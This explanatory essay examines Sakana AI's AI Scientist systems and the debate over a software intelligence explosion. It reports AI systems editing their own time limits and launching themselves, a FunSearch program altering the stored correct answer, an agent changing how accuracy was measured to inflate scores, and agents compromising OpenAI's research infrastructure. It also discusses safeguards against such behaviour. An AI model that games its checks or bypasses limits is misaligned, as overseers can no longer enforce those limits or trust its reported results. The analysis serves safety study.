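Sakana AI announced in August 2024 that the system sometimes did unexpected things to improve its chance of success, such as "modifying and launching its own execution script". The story spread quickly. In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) wrote that the system had tried to get around its resource limits and launch new instances of itself. Lu and colleagues wrote that bypassing limits set by people could matter for AI safety. In the account by Dharna and colleagues, the developers call the edits "sneaky" and ask what a more devious agent might try.

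The programmer Jimmy Koppel had a simpler explanation, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. Aider, the coding assistant, shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. If the error is a time-out, removing the time limit is an obvious fix. Alexander agreed that the system was not really trying to get more resources, and described it as a coding tool whose makers had done nothing to stop it from changing its own code.

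AI Scientist-v1 treated time-outs as errors to fix, which supports Koppel's account of the time limit. Raising the limit is also a much smaller change than speeding up an experiment, and the model's instructions in the published code include no rule against it. The edit that Sakana AI showed appears to be in the experiment file, which the model was supposed to change, and not in the separate program that runs the experiments. If so, "its own execution script" was a misleading description.

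The same process also made a repair that the developers welcomed. They had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, and the model fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. It treated both the missing folder and the time limit as obstacles to a program finishing.

The other incidents, which Koppel's explanation does not cover, look like ordinary programming mistakes. Saving too many checkpoints filled the disk and did not help the experiment. By the developers' own account, the self-launching program called itself endlessly and crashed, though they present it as an attempt to run for longer. They quote nothing the model wrote that would show a plan.

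Even if Koppel is right, the time-limit edits are a safety problem, because the developers wanted the limit to hold and the model tried to change it. Dharna and colleagues report a more striking case from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs to solve mathematical problems. One of its programs found where the computer had stored the correct answer and changed that answer to make it easier to match. A system that keeps whatever passes a test can keep tricks like this without any intention to cheat.

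The stories also do not show how common the behaviour was. In the runs reported in 2024, more than 500 ideas passed the novelty check, but Lu and colleagues do not say how many experiments timed out or how often the model made the code faster instead of changing the time limit. Testing for intent would require a different experiment, in which the instructions clearly forbid changing the limit. If the model still changed it, the case for deliberate evasion would be stronger, especially if it also tried to hide the edit.

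### Safeguards

Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container, limiting its storage and blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar. A storage limit would have stopped the checkpoints from filling nearly a terabyte, and the internet restriction would prevent the system from downloading unfamiliar libraries. Enforcing a time limit also requires a timer that the model cannot edit, such as one that runs outside the container and shuts the container down.

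Users of AI Scientist-v2 seem to decide for themselves whether to isolate it. According to *AI Scientist v2*, an unofficial course page, Sakana AI's documentation warns that the system runs code written by a language model and recommends isolating it with Docker, a tool for creating containers.

The Agentic Scientist already runs its agents in containers. Lange and colleagues write that when an agent drafts the task, the system also checks before the search begins that the starting program can finish its full workload inside the container. This should catch some time-outs before an agent has to repair them.

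## Automated AI research and the argument for an intelligence explosion

AI research differs from other research in that its results can improve the researcher. If an AI system could do this work without people, it might build a better system, which could build a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

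Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a more detailed version for the research organisation Forethought. They ask what would happen if the stock of computer chips stayed the same and AI improved only through software, meaning better algorithms, training methods, data and supporting programs. Chip factories could not slow down such an explosion. The argument has four premises:

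- AI systems can do all the research that leads to better AI.
- The results make the next AI systems better at research.
- Further improvements do not become harder to find too quickly.
- A shortage of computing power does not hold the research back.

Good's reasoning covers only the first two. An AI system could satisfy both and still not start an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI systems' ability to find them.

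### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson express this race as a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. They count software as doubled when the same chips yield twice as much useful thinking, either because the AI needs less computation to run or because it has become more capable.

To double software, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But once AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table applies this formula with a first doubling of one month, the figure Eth and Davidson use for illustration.

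| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fourth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 8 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 2.4 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 11 days | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 8 days | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times better. When r is below 1, progress can start fast but slows down. If r is 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined. When r is above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time. That is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

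Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, the research group Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out some gains, such as improvements made after a model's main training, and put r for AI software at about 1 to 4.

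Those gains came while researchers had growing computing power for experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. That range is consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion, so the historical data cannot show which would happen.

In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson guesses that there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress doing so. Forethought's model assumes that research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. A reader objected in a comment on the follow-up that people might mistake the formal presentation for evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds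 suggestive but very uncertain evidence that r is above 1. It criticises the data and models behind existing estimates and calls for targeted experiments.

### How the makers see their work

Eth and Davidson base their estimates of r on research by people, not on The AI Scientist, but the system's makers do connect it to this argument. Jeff Clune told UBC Computer Science, in *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research*, that future versions could form whole communities of AI agents that build on their own discoveries. His co-author Shengran Hu went further, suggesting that the system could use its discoveries to become better at making new ones.

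Only Hu's version describes an intelligence explosion. A community of agents could add to scientific knowledge for years without any of them becoming more capable.

Sakana AI set up its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in June 2026 to pursue AI that improves itself. The plan begins with "agent-native" models, designed from the start to carry out tasks rather than chat. These models would power an AI Scientist, which would then build better models. In the next phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. The company expects to need far less computing power than the largest laboratories, and hopes that countries such as Japan could then build advanced AI on national budgets.

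Two of the original developers are now elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues list Recursive as the current affiliation of both Clune and Cong Lu.

### Whether the system can do all of AI research

The Agentic Scientist's work on Doc-to-LoRA, described earlier, is good evidence that an AI system can find a useful idea within a well-defined problem. Lange and colleagues report that the system's main idea, choosing among the adjustments to the language model based on the question, accounted for most of the improvement and reached 90.8 per cent accuracy on its own. The system also worked out why its other attempts had failed, finding that the adjustments themselves had already been adequate.

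However, people had defined the problem and supplied the method, its code and the measure of success. Two of The Agentic Scientist's developers had also worked on Doc-to-LoRA. The result also depended on the language model. Runs with Claude and GPT came close to a perfect score, while a run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed below 50 per cent.

In a second project, the system, running on Claude, designed an optimiser, a program that finds good solutions by testing many candidates and moving towards the better ones. It took a simplified form of CMA-ES, a standard optimiser, and added three small neural networks to adjust the search. Lange and colleagues tested the result on seven simulated robot tasks not used in the design. It matched or beat CMA-ES on five, and the team has added it to evosax, an open-source collection of optimisers.

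The developers say that fully autonomous research agents explore too narrow a range of ideas, which they call a limited "ideation radius", and favour short-sighted improvements. The Agentic Scientist is meant to reduce both problems. Lu and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that it was unclear how far AI could produce ideas resembling the great conceptual leaps of science.

Sakana AI's researchers expect many of the present faults to disappear as models improve. Newer models have received higher review scores, which fits this view, as does a finding they cite that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. Longer tasks mainly show that AI is getting better at carrying out projects. Choosing a project is a separate skill, which the experiments with The Agentic Scientist barely test because people chose the problems.

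### Whether its results improve the next AI

One experiment by Lange and colleagues comes close to AI improving AI. They had The Agentic Scientist, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrite the program that trains Qwen2.5-Math, an openly available language model, to solve mathematical problems. Over 50 rounds, the system received the model's scores on a validation set but not on the final test. The best program raised accuracy on that test from 47.8 to 68.0 per cent.

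The improvement came from combining and tuning techniques that other researchers had published. The system could look these up online, and Claude had probably seen them in training. Much human progress in AI also comes from combining known methods, so this need not count against the system. But published techniques eventually run out, and an intelligence explosion would require the system to keep finding new ones.

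More importantly, The Agentic Scientist used a stronger model to improve Qwen2.5-Math. The stronger model itself was unchanged, so the system's next run was no more capable. To improve itself repeatedly, the system would have to make the model that runs it better at research, then use the improved model to do the same again.

Sakana AI's earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrote its own code and more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. However, it changed only the program around the language model, not the model itself.

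No published version of The AI Scientist has improved the language models that run it. Sakana AI could hardly have tried this with Claude or GPT, because other companies control their training. In its report on a symposium in Tokyo (Sakana AI, 2026), the company announced that it would begin training its own language models from scratch. It hopes to release the first, a small one, in spring 2027. At the symposium, its chief executive, David Ha, described a plan for a loop in which an AI Scientist refines the company's models. The company is recruiting people to build the infrastructure for this loop.

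### Computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers learn a great deal by training models and seeing what happens, so a million automated researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same chips. Past progress in software may have depended more on growth in computing power than on growth in the number of researchers. If so, the historical estimates of r are too high for fixed hardware.

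Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the answer was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts. These replies are plausible, but Eth and Davidson concede that useful experiments may have to grow with the best models, which would cancel the efficiency gains, and they treat the issue as open.

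The AI Scientist's results offer only limited support for this argument. Each Doc-to-LoRA training run was limited to three hours on one chip, and each of the five tasks in the wider comparison allowed at most four chips for three hours. Experiments this small can evidently produce useful results, but nobody has shown that the resulting methods also improve the largest models, which train for months in large data centres.

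Lange and colleagues also tested whether adding automated researchers speeds up the work, using the Qwen2.5-Math task. Two agents working in parallel roughly matched a single agent's best score in less than half the time. Four agents did no better than two, perhaps because they kept pursuing similar ideas. The test covered one task, with three runs for each setting, so it is weak evidence about what thousands of agents could do. It is still relevant to the simple model behind the table, which assumes that ten researchers achieve in one month what one achieves in ten. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and that correcting it would bring the result for every value of r closer to steady exponential growth. They expect AI systems to waste less effort than people do, because copies can share their memories.

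Training time is another limit, because software cannot keep doubling every few days through new models alone if each one needs several months of training. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms would shorten training, and that developers can improve a system between training runs by changing the programs around it. However, a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner cannot also use it to train a larger model.

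### Judgement and checking

Even if AI agents ran every experiment, someone would still have to decide which ones were worth running and whether to believe the results. Eth and Davidson's model begins only after AI has taken over this work too, so it can't be used to estimate how hard that step is. Experts disagree about how far automation can go, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) attributes their disagreements at a July 2025 workshop to different assumptions.

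Automatic checks have already failed in The Agentic Scientist's own work. In two of three runs on the Qwen2.5-Math task with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed how the program measured accuracy. In one case, the program took a majority vote over several answers instead of marking a single answer, which raised the score without improving the training. The instructions did not forbid this, and neither the automatic tests nor the rubrics caught it. Lange and colleagues found the changes only when they inspected the programs by hand.

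Like the time-limit edits of 2024, these changes exploited the lack of a written rule against them. Sakana AI has seen other self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in use, and it calls such failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

Inflated scores are a more serious problem in a loop where each system develops the next. If a system keeps a change because of an inflated score, its successor inherits a false improvement and may judge the next change less reliably. Measured progress could then accelerate while real progress stalled. Lange and colleagues suggest using reviewers built on several different models, repeating experiments independently, and setting the final tests before the search begins. These checks would make false gains rarer, but the time and computing power they require would slow the loop down.

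### The leading laboratories

In one respect, the largest AI companies are closer than Sakana AI to having AI improve the models that do the research, because they train the models their own researchers use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes agents at these companies writing code, repairing research infrastructure and running experiments. In some projects the agents also test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

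According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. Anthropic says it has not reached recursive self-improvement, but that this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

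Producing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than a factor of eight. If coding once took half of a project's time and is now eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project is only about 1.8 times faster. Its pace then depends mostly on the remaining work, including choosing experiments and waiting for results.

OpenAI is also cautious about the final step, full recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Turing Post reported that the company had admitted it did not yet know how to reach that step safely. After agents compromised research infrastructure, OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release while it made the training environments more secure.

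The AI Scientist and the large laboratories provide evidence for different premises of the argument for an intelligence explosion. The AI Scientist covers the whole research process, from idea to paper, but it works on small problems and does not improve the models it runs on. The large laboratories use AI to help build its successors, while people direct the work.

### Proposals to slow the loop

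AISI warns that faster AI research could outpace efforts to measure what new models can do and to test safeguards for them. A software explosion would also make many proposed rules less effective, because they apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Eth and Davidson point out that better software would let developers build dangerous models below that threshold. They recommend watching for early signs of an explosion inside companies and putting safeguards in place before AI research is fully automated.

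Some people in the AI industry want governments to control the pace of development directly. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for doing so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

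Such a wait would matter little if r were well below 1, because progress would slow down by itself. If r were 2, the table's ten doublings would take about 100 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would greatly lengthen the process. The rule's effect would also depend heavily on what counts as a "much stronger" model. A developer could make many small improvements without triggering the rule, or improve the programs around a model without changing the model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.
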